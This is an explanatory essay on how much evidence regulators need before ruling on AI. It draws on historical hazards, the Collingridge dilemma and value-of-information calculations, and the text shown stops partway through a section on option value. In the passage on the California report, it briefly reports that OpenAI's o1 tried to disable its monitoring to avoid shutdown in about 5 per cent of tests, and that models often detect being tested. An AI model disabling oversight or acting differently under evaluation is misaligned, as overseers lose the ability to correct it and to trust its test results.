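# When Is There Enough Evidence to Regulate Fast-Moving AI?

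## What is a regulator deciding when it says there is not enough evidence?

A regulator is a public body with legal power over some activity, such as an aviation authority for aircraft or a medicines agency for drugs. When a new technology arrives in its field, the regulator seldom knows much about how the technology will behave in wide use. It can write rules based on the little it knows, or it can wait and learn more while people keep using the technology. Regulators faced this choice earlier with cars, chemicals and nuclear power. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it pressing because AI systems change faster than governments usually write law.

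At any given time, a regulator has three choices. It can issue a binding rule now, keep gathering evidence and decide later, or drop the matter and move its staff to other work. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties, such as a speed limit enforced by fines. Guidance, such as a sign advising a lower speed on a bend, carries no penalty, and a voluntary commitment, such as a haulage firm's promise to keep its lorries slow, can be withdrawn.

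A regulator can regulate, decline to regulate, or defer the decision, though public argument often leaves out the third option. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* includes deferral and recommends real options analysis, a method that treats the chance to decide later as valuable in itself. Analysts have so far applied the method to regulation only sporadically.

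### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator that imposes binding rules early may write a needless rule for a danger that turns out to be tiny or absent, or a misdirected rule that fails to address a real danger. If it waits, it may write a good rule too late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies on health and environmental hazards, includes examples of errors from acting early and from waiting.

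In 1976 American officials acted against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The measures caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks. Leaded petrol is an example of the opposite error, acting too late. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that lead in petrol would probably damage health, and an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Governments began to phase lead out only in the 1970s, when leaded petrol was putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year in both the United States and Europe. Lead levels in children's blood fell quickly once the phase-out began, which gives some idea of the harm the delay had done.

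Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter on false alarms, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless precaution. They judged only four to be needless: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In most of the others, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, an alarm had not led to regulation, or the measure had replaced one risk with another. The agency concludes that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

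The finding is good evidence that people complain of needless rules too readily. It is weaker evidence about how often early rules go wrong, because the count includes only rules against dangers that did not exist and leaves out clumsy or over-strict rules against real dangers. The agency also chose its cases of late action on the advice of editors and an advisory board, so comparing their number with the four false alarms does not show how likely each kind of mistake is.

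The agency judged that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier in all nine of its histories of health hazards that regulators addressed too late. Japanese officials, for instance, identified Minamata disease in 1956 and traced it to effluent from a chemical factory. The government did not stop the discharge or ban eating the contaminated fish, and it accepted methylmercury as the cause only in 1968, the year the factory stopped using the process responsible.

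Another chapter deals with drinking-water pipes in New England. From the late 1960s, manufacturers lined them with a plastic made using the solvent PCE, which leached into the water. Over 700 miles of this pipe were in the ground before anyone discovered the leaching in 1976. David Ozonoff, who wrote the chapter, suggests that the failure to act on earlier warnings about the solvent may have been due to a failed duty of care, or to uncertainty about what evidence would trigger action. He adds that science alone cannot settle how much evidence is enough. If he is right, a regulator that is waiting for enough evidence needs someone to define how much that is.

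### Why "not yet" is a decision

While a regulator waits, the law stays as it is, even if no law covers the product. People keep buying the product, companies keep investing in it, and any harm it does continues. In *The Law of "Not Now"*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2014) therefore treat deferral as an act that opponents can at least potentially challenge in court. They find that American agencies often defer decisions, sometimes possibly harming public health or national security. Agencies have legitimate reasons to defer, because they have limited staff and money and must set priorities, but deferrals often result from the administration's general policy.

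An official who says there is not enough evidence may mean it literally, or may mean that the agency has no staff to spare or that the government does not want a rule. More study can help only in the first case.

Some delay is necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* acknowledges that reasoned decisions take time, but says that unjustified delay does significant harm to the public and to regulated companies. By default, US law requires agencies to act within a reasonable time, which leaves them considerable latitude. Waiting can also be the best choice if the expected evidence might change the decision and little harm happens in the meantime. Economists can estimate the benefit of getting that evidence, which they call the value of information.

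Outsiders, though, can't easily tell whether a regulator is still gathering evidence or has quietly dropped the matter, because it issues no rule in either case. The visible difference is a plan specifying which facts the regulator is seeking, who is collecting them, and when the collecting ends.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard statement of the problem in AI policy, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that do not work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence risk leaving society exposed to harm that a rule could have prevented. The report is a survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and it grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to this second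 edition, including nominees of over 30 countries, and it makes no policy recommendations.

The dilemma is serious because the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A legislator who began drafting from the half-hour figure would already be relying on outdated evidence.

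Fast progress also makes rules more likely to target the wrong thing. Some current rules require stricter risk management from developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computation when the models answer, so training computation may now be the wrong measure.

Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two sources, and waiting helps with only one of them. The first is a gap in scientific understanding. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release do not reliably show how it will behave afterwards. Research may narrow this gap in time. The second is that AI companies have information that outsiders lack about training data, safety problems during development and the results of internal tests. A regulator could wait for years and learn none of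 it unless someone required or persuaded the companies to share it. Partly for this reason, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to use measures such as disclosure requirements and incident reporting. A regulator can therefore impose a narrow binding rule mainly to gather evidence.

The strength of the evidence also varies by risk. It is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks that may come with future capabilities, it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. The claim that "there is not enough evidence to regulate AI" is therefore too broad to check unless it names a risk and a rule. AI researchers and policymakers openly disagree about how much evidence a given rule needs.

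### The older dilemma of 1980

The best-known earlier version comes from the British historian of science David Collingridge, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that the effects are coming and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

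Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

In the 2026 version of the evidence dilemma, the problem with waiting is the harm that happens meanwhile. The Collingridge dilemma adds that the regulator's power to do anything about the harm shrinks as the evidence improves. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a political reason. Over time, people and firms develop an interest in keeping a technology as it is. The article also recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can stand, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, and overfishing follows even where laws exist to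 prevent it.

History does not support a literal reading of Collingridge's dilemma, which would make control impossible. The dilemma does not even fit the car very well. Croy's list of things that nobody could have anticipated in 1908 includes lead in petrol, yet experts warned about it in 1925, when a substitute was available and leaded petrol had only just come to market. For a time, people knew enough and could still change course easily, but regulators did not act.

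Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at small cost. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that a decision-maker who cannot predict anything cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody foresaw the pollution. The objection is a good one against complete ignorance, but Croy also points out that complete ignorance is rare. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than those of the car in 1908. Most technologies sit somewhere in between, where some prediction is possible and an easily corrected rule can be worth its cost.

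How hard a technology is to regulate depends largely on how it does harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of regulation and finds the most success where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Regulators have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where it is hard to analyse how a disaster might unfold, but a limited number of competent organisations run the systems with several layers of backup. They have struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. Driverless cars and delivery drones are mostly easier cases, because people mainly fear collisions, which authorities already know how to count. General-purpose AI looks much more like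 a diffuse, hard-to-define capability.

### Permission for one product, rules for all

Regulators say there is "not enough evidence" when deciding whether a particular product may go into use, such as a drug, an aircraft, or one company's vehicles on certain streets. They also say it when deciding, separately, whether all products of a kind need a general rule and what that rule should require.

When a medicines agency lacks evidence on a new drug, the drug stays off the market and its maker has to run more trials. But if an agency lacks evidence for a general rule, products stay in use and the public carries the risk in the meantime. Arguments about evidence are often about which of these two defaults should apply.

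Pilots provide evidence on both questions, which is one reason people confuse the two. A pilot is a limited, supervised use of a technology meant to produce evidence for a wider decision. For example, a school might ban phones in one year group for a term, and have teachers keep notes, to help it decide what to do across the whole school. In a staged rollout, use widens step by step, and each step depends on the record of the previous one. Learner drivers, for example, drive first with a supervisor, then alone with restrictions, then without restrictions.

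Suppose a city lets one company run 200 delivery robots on its pavements for a year, at walking pace, with a person watching each one by video, and nobody gets hurt. That is a reason to let the company carry on under the same terms, but a poor reason to conclude that pavement robots need no rule. These robots already had a speed cap and a human watcher, and a careless competitor might do much worse. If anything, the results are a reason to make those restrictions a rule for everyone. Likewise, if the robots had hurt people, the city could have withdrawn the company's permit and still not known whether other companies' robots would cause the same injuries, or whether ordinary negligence law would deal with them well enough.

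### Ending the wait

A pilot, or any other wait for evidence, can continue indefinitely unless someone sets a stopping rule. A stopping rule states in advance which results or what date will end the evidence-gathering and lead to a decision. For example, a patient starting a new migraine drug might agree with the doctor to try it for three months and then keep taking it only if the attacks have halved. Without that agreement, the patient could keep extending the trial by another month.

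A trigger is a measurable condition that brings a duty or rule into effect as soon as it is met. For example, a water company might announce that a ban on garden hoses will begin when its reservoir falls below 40 per cent. Officials have already made the decision and only the starting date is open, whereas under a stopping rule they still have to decide once the rule is met.

Lead time is the delay between deciding that a rule is necessary and having it in force. A traveller who flies on 1 July and whose passport takes ten weeks to arrive has to apply by 22 April, even if other parts of the trip are still unsettled. Regulators also have to count back from a deadline. If a regulator wants a rule in force at the start of 2030 and the rule takes three years to write, it has to decide by the start of 2027, and the evidence behind that decision will be at least three years old when the rule takes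 effect.

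## How much evidence do people want before AI is regulated?

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to write safety commitments and keep them. Much of the argument over the bill was about evidence. Several Californian members of Congress had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and in his veto message he asked for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. He then asked a group of academics what such an approach might look like.

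The people in that argument disagreed about what counts as evidence and what a government may do before it has much of it, though none of them was against evidence.

### The case for a high standard

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect the main calls for a high standard of evidence before criticising them. The venture capitalist Martin Casado argues that governments should keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of older computer systems. If a model only repeats instructions that a search engine would find, a rule aimed at the model prevents little. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford made a narrower request in 2024, asking for strong evidence of risk before "highly committal" policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote in their book *AI Snake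 Oil* that there are no past data for checking anyone's estimate of the probability of disaster from human-level AI.

Acting on weak evidence can also be bad policy for reasons that aren't specific to AI. A regulator that assigns staff to a speculative danger has fewer people to work on known ones. Weak evidence is easy to find, so a regulator that accepts it has no good grounds for rejecting the next alarming story. Officials who pick the worst-looking danger from a list of rough guesses are also likely to pick one they have overestimated. If fifty new technologies were equally dangerous, for example, the guesses would differ only by their mistakes, and the technology that looked worst would be the one whose danger officials had overestimated most. Some economists add that passing a bill early gives up the option of writing a better one later.

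All this is a reason to lower a shaky estimate, but not to zero, which is what a government does in practice when it ignores a danger until it has proof. How much evidence a rule needs depends on what the rule costs. Suppose a danger, if real, would do $100 million of harm that a rule could prevent. A rule costing $1 million is worth having if the danger is more than 1 per cent likely, while a rule costing $50 million is worth having only if the danger is more than 50 per cent likely.

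### Harms that nobody can observe first

In June 2025, the academics Newsom had approached published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Like an earlier edition of the international safety report, it sorted AI risks by how much evidence there was of them. People had already documented scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and privacy violations. The evidence was growing but unclear for AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, large-scale disruption of jobs, and loss of human control. Some experts expected society-wide harm from this second group of risks within months, while others thought it was decades away. Risks can move between the groups quickly, as cybersecurity had by the international report's 2026 edition.

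Asking for evidence first is reasonable for the documented harms, since officials can count victims and compare the numbers with earlier ones. For catastrophes, the same demand means waiting for one to happen. A writer for Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared this to nuclear winter, which nobody wants to learn about by living through it. A lack of past disasters is also weak reassurance. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and think its good record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

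Bommasani and colleagues want governments to accept a wider range of evidence, including simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. They point out that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do terrible damage. But the comparison is generous to AI research, because physicists could predict a bomb's effects from well-tested theory, while Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe current methods of evaluating AI as immature. One of their examples is a test in which OpenAI's o1 model, led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down, tried to disable the monitoring about 5 per cent of the time. This shows that a model can behave this way, but a regulator can learn little from it about how often a model would do so in ordinary use. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, so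 a reassuring result may be less reliable than it seems.

Transformer proposed that experts, companies and governments agree in advance which test results would bring in which restrictions. Companies would have to test regularly, and no further rule would apply until there was evidence for it. Transformer also challenged people who call for evidence to name the results that would satisfy them. That is fair, though an honest sceptic may not yet know enough about the danger to answer.

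### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues suspect that some calls for more evidence are meant to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. An American Cancer Society study had already found in 1954 that smokers had a 52 per cent higher death rate, and the US Surgeon General had formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research while paying for public statements that played up the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet.

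Oil companies behaved similarly. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute warned the American Petroleum Institute, which had commissioned its report, that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Casper and colleagues print the 1965 testimony, a 1990 argument against climate action and the 2024 letter about SB 1047 side by side without names, and the three are hard to tell apart. They also report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies.

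The resemblance is a good reason to ask who gains from a delay and what they know privately. It is poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because the comparison includes only industries whose products turned out to be harmful. Someone asking for more evidence against saccharin, one of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner counted, would have sounded much the same and been right. Business ties are also a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't affect whether it is sound.

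Tobacco also differs from the most feared AI risks because researchers had counted the deaths from smoking by 1965. Congress had the data but lacked the will to act. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe. Climate change is the closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before they could measure it, and the oil companies' private models agreed with academic ones. Bommasani and colleagues use both histories but say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Many AI companies have acknowledged a need for transparency and published safety frameworks. The comparison applies best to access, since the tobacco and oil companies held some of the most important evidence and chose what to release.

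### Rules that produce evidence

AI companies have a similar choice today. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes turned aggressive and even threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for the effects of their models in use.

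Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

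They list 15 goals of this kind, and most would require developers or assessors to document or report something. Developers would register their most capable models with the government, including models they use only internally. An independent assessor would examine each model and report its methods and how much access the developer allowed. Developers would document whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down, and would report serious incidents promptly. Two further goals would help hold companies to account. Governments would see all the documents and the public a redacted version, and courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.

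Documentation rules require companies to keep records that they now have an incentive to avoid. Lawyers advise them not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent in a lawsuit could use an engineer's worried email against them. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted nine of the 15 measures fully in place in the European Union, while Britain and the United States each had only one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed disclosure laws.

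Bommasani's position is close to this. In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 other scholars published a paper in *Science* on how policy can help produce evidence faster. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said they wanted companies to disclose how they reduce risks, have outsiders test models before release, and publish the test conditions, such as how much time the testers had. They also wanted a safe harbour to legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith.

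The California report explains why testers need legal protection. Many companies' terms of service forbid the probing that safety research involves, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection similar to what cybersecurity testers already have. Bommasani and colleagues also propose a system for reporting harms after release. They cite the confidential aviation safety reports that NASA collects for the Federal Aviation Administration, which let regulators learn of dangers without necessarily imposing new requirements.

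Casper and colleagues treat the cost of such rules as almost negligible compared with the risks. That is plausible for a registration form. Independent assessments cost more, and smaller firms would feel the expense most if the rules covered them, but the leading developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments. Companies may also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence should work. A harder problem is that companies have a reason to write documents defensively once courts can compare them. Outside testing can partly check this, and it can also find dangers the developer has missed.

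### What evidence reaches regulators now

American agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and must consider those comments before they finish the rule. Some scholars worry that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical information that only the companies can interpret. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. Removing duplicates and attachments left 2,664. They used a language model to extract citations from the comments, after checking it against 101 documents annotated by hand, and adjusted their comparisons for comment length.

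A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how often other groups cited sources, as a multiple of the business figure.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
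| University | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Three of these differences could be due to chance: trade associations' use of research, and universities' and government bodies' use of legal sources. But businesses clearly relied mostly on websites, while trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, supplied legal and government sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but they note that companies have other routes, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

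Tran and colleagues also suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, given how little evidence the companies cite. Their data are not enough to support this, because they counted citations without examining what each was for and did not match the businesses in the sample to the people making the calls. Their "website" category can also include technical reports on a company's own site, so some of the most relevant industry evidence may be counted in the category that looks weakest.

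About 42 per cent of the research citations in the comments were to preprints, papers released before peer review, and no type of commenter used them significantly more than another. A regulator that accepted only peer-reviewed work would therefore exclude about two-fifths of the research people send it, including much of the newest work. Just 38 organisations made 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. They included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses, so an official looking for one-sided evidence would learn more by checking who wrote the cited work than by checking the commenter's sector.

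### How much time there is

Producing evidence before writing firmer rules takes time. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for starting with transparency laws because detailed rules can turn into empty ritual and laws are hard to undo. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. An earlier Transformer article allowed 24 months for legislation. At that speed, passing a disclosure law, collecting a year of reports and then passing a second law would take five years.

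Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that delay can do far more harm than people expect. Complexity theory studies systems with many interacting parts, such as power grids and financial markets, where a small failure can set off others. In such systems the harm from waiting often multiplies, while the burden of acting early only adds up. Suppose the number of firms affected by a fault in a widely used trading program doubles every month, and a precaution against it costs the same amount every month. After six months, 64 times as many firms are affected, but the precaution has cost only six times its monthly price. They compare this with a pandemic, in which closing a border helps most before anyone knows much about the disease. They would let regulators act on incomplete results, for instance by tightening a safety standard when interim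 tests reveal a dangerous capability.

This argument depends on the harm spreading. Kolt and colleagues accept that AI systems in closed settings, with few connections to anything else, probably pose less severe risks, and the harm from delaying their regulation may grow slowly or not at all. The harm from acting early can also multiply if a restriction holds back a technology whose benefits build on one another. In an epidemic, officials can count cases and see within weeks how fast they are doubling, but nobody keeps a comparable count of AI failures. Without one, officials may act early against a spread that never comes, as with swine flu. The argument therefore supports incident reporting and powers that a regulator can use quickly more clearly than it supports any particular restriction.

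Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect more time because they think AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly, as they expect. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier likened AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development by automating AI research. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research projects, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, as an early warning of such automation.

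Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in hospitals, courts and offices, where regulators could watch the effects build up and respond. It gives much less protection against a hacker or a terrorist, who can use a model without waiting for an organisation to change its habits. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Partly for this reason, they want managing AI risk to centre on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Building resilience also requires less evidence about AI than most rules do. A hospital that repairs its software and practises working without computers is better off whether or not its next attacker uses AI. But if organisations adopt new technology slowly, hospitals and power companies may be just as slow to build their defences.

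## When is more evidence worth waiting for?

More evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the regulator's decision. For example, someone who will carry an umbrella whatever the forecast does not need to check it.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) estimates that halving traffic pollution in a population with 18,530 strokes a year would prevent about 375 of them, with a plausible range from 120 to 800. It supposes that officials would adopt a policy only if it prevented more than 500. On current evidence they would reject the policy, but research might show that the true figure is 600 and change their minds. Research that narrowed the range to between 250 and 450 might interest scientists or reassure the public, but it would have no value for the decision because officials would still reject the policy.

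### Putting a price on evidence

Three formulas express this idea in numbers. Jackson and colleagues write them in terms of benefits, but costs are easier to count for regulation. Let C(a, s) be the total cost, including harm, of taking action a when the state of the world is s. E is an average weighted by probability, and minₐ means choosing the action with the lowest cost.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is what a regulator would gain, on average, by learning the truth before choosing:

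EVPI = minₐ E[C(a, s)] − E[minₐ C(a, s)]

The first term is the loss from choosing now, and the second is the loss from finding out and then choosing. No study can be worth more than the difference between them, so a regulator can reject a study without looking at its design if it costs more than that.

Real studies are imperfect. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from a particular study, whose result is z:

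EVSI = minₐ E[C(a, s)] − E[minₐ E[C(a, s) | z]]

The inner average uses the probabilities updated with the study's result. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the two terms are equal and the study's value is zero.

The last formula takes off the costs:

Net value = EVSI − cost of delay − cost of the study

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, several of whom worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, define the cost of delay in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (2022) as the difference between what a result would be worth today and what it will be worth when it arrives.

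### A worked example

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new AI system can help criminals break into hospital computers. If it can and nobody regulates it, it will do $100 million of harm. A rule restricting who may use the system would cost $20 million and cut that harm to $20 million. These numbers are invented, and later amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Cost if dangerous | Cost if harmless | Average cost |
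| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule now | 40 | 20 | 26 |
| Never regulate | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 40 | 0 | 12 |

If the regulator has to choose today, it should adopt the rule, because the average loss is 26 with the rule and 30 without it. Perfect information would reduce the average loss to 12, so it is worth 14.

Now suppose the regulator can run a pilot, for instance by giving the system to a few supervised security teams and watching what they manage to do with it. If the system is dangerous, the pilot raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time (a sensitivity of 0.8). If it is harmless, the pilot gives the all-clear 90 per cent of the time (a specificity of 0.9). The regulator will adopt the rule after an alarm and do nothing after an all-clear.

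| Pilot result | The system is | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | dangerous | 0.24 | 40 | 9.6 |
| Alarm | harmless | 0.07 | 20 | 1.4 |
| All-clear | dangerous | 0.06 | 100 | 6.0 |
| All-clear | harmless | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 17, which is 9 less than the 26 for a rule now. So the pilot is worth 9 if its result arrives at once and costs nothing.

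That figure depends heavily on what the regulator believed beforehand. The rule is worth having if the danger is more than 25 per cent likely, since it costs 20 and prevents 80 of harm if the danger is real. If the regulator had started at 90 per cent, an all-clear would have lowered its estimate only to 67 per cent. It would have adopted the rule anyway, so the pilot would have been worth nothing. If it had started at 2 per cent, an alarm would have raised its estimate only to 14 per cent, still too low to justify the rule. This pilot can change the decision only for a regulator that starts between 4 and 60 per cent.

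### The cost of delay

The pilot takes time, and a dangerous system does harm while it runs. Suppose the delayed rule prevents 25 less harm than a rule now would. This extra harm occurs only when the system is dangerous and the pilot detects the danger, which happens 24 per cent of the time. (If the pilot misses the danger, the full 100 of harm happens in any case.) So the delay adds 0.24 × 25 = 6 of harm on average. The pilot itself costs 1, so its net value is 9 − 6 − 1 = 2. Harm and costs together average 24 if the regulator waits and 26 if it imposes the rule now, so it should wait.

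If the delay makes 40 units of the harm unpreventable, it adds 9.6 to the average loss from waiting. That brings the loss to 27.6, and the regulator should act now. The two choices are equally good when the delay makes about 33 units unpreventable. A shorter delay therefore strengthens the case for a pilot. The regulator can shorten it by drafting the rule while the pilot is running, or by using a sequential test, which lets it end the pilot as soon as the results are clear enough.

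Hagiwara and colleagues found that a quick, rough study can be more useful than a slow, careful one. They compared two toxicity tests for a hypothetical chemical to which 350 million people were exposed. One took a year, cost $5,000 and left a wide range of uncertainty. The other took five years, cost $5 million and left a much narrower range. For a regulator that weighed costs against benefits and knew little about the chemical beforehand, the quick test reduced expected costs by about $7 billion compared with deciding at once. The slow test raised them by about $2.3 billion because people were exposed for longer.

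In a second scenario, the regulator already knew more about the chemical, and the slow test became worth doing again. The regulator would now cut exposure by only 24 per cent straight away, compared with 73 per cent on the earlier evidence, so it gave up less by waiting. A regulator loses most by waiting when it already has good reason to act strongly.

They also modelled a regulator that acts only when it is 95 per cent sure that a risk is above a set limit. Before counting the price of the test, this regulator could never lose by ordering one, however slow, because without new evidence it would do nothing. Similarly, in the hospital example, when the delay makes 40 unpreventable, a regulator that won't act without proof compares the pilot (27.6) with never regulating (30) and thinks it has saved money. Adopting the rule at once would have cost only 26.

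### Option value

The pilot is useful only because the regulator can still adopt the rule afterwards. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". The idea goes back to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises them as showing that a decision-maker with an all-or-nothing choice should lean towards delay if the action is irreversible, its future benefits are uncertain, and there is a chance to learn about them. This can hold even when waiting has drawbacks.

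The usual example is a forest that someone wants to turn into farmland. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that the value of the crops is fairly predictable, while nobody yet knows what the forest's species may be worth. The owner can still clear the forest in ten years, but cannot restore it once it is cleared. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out the value of preserving the forest now and deciding later, so it favours clearing too much. Arrow and Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an efficient policy would generally restrict the harmful activity to some extent. This idea of option value began as an argument for holding back development, though people now cite it mainly as a reason not to regulate new technology.

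Rules can also be stricter or looser, and economists have disagreed about whether the result still holds when people can choose how much to do. Narain and colleagues think it usually does and that the exceptions are unlikely to matter much in practice. On their account, the more people expect to learn, the closer their first step should be to the one that leaves the most freedom later.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company cannot recover all the money it spends on a factory if demand collapses, so it should often wait to build even when the factory looks profitable. This version is called real options.

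*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the values used in the two traditions are slightly different quantities. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what learning adds once the decision has been postponed. In the hospital example, when delay makes 25 of harm unpreventable, never regulating costs 30 and waiting for the pilot costs 24, so the chance to learn is worth 6. Regulating now costs 26, which saves only 4 compared with never regulating. Since 6 is more than 4, the regulator should wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain from being able to postpone at all, which is 26 − 24, or 2. If delay makes 40 of harm unpreventable, the quasi-option value falls to 2.4, which is less than 4, and the option value falls to zero. The regulator should then act now, even though the chance to learn is still worth something.

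There is little evidence about how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but had much less effect than ordinary questions such as how to count the benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three-quarters of what people would pay for the improvement.

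### Harm and rules can both be irreversible

In regulation, unlike the forest example, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. A company that has redesigned its product to comply with a rule cannot recover the cost if the rule turns out to be pointless, and nobody can undo injuries the product has already caused. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait, while irreparable damage is a reason to act early.

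Pindyck imagined a factory region emitting 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. A policy costing $2 billion would stop the emissions permanently. Each ton does $20 of damage a year for as long as it lasts, and 2 per cent of the accumulated pollution breaks down each year. With interest at 4 per cent, stopping now prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so the policy passes a standard cost-benefit test. In ten years, people will learn whether the damage is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. At $10, the policy would not be worth its cost.

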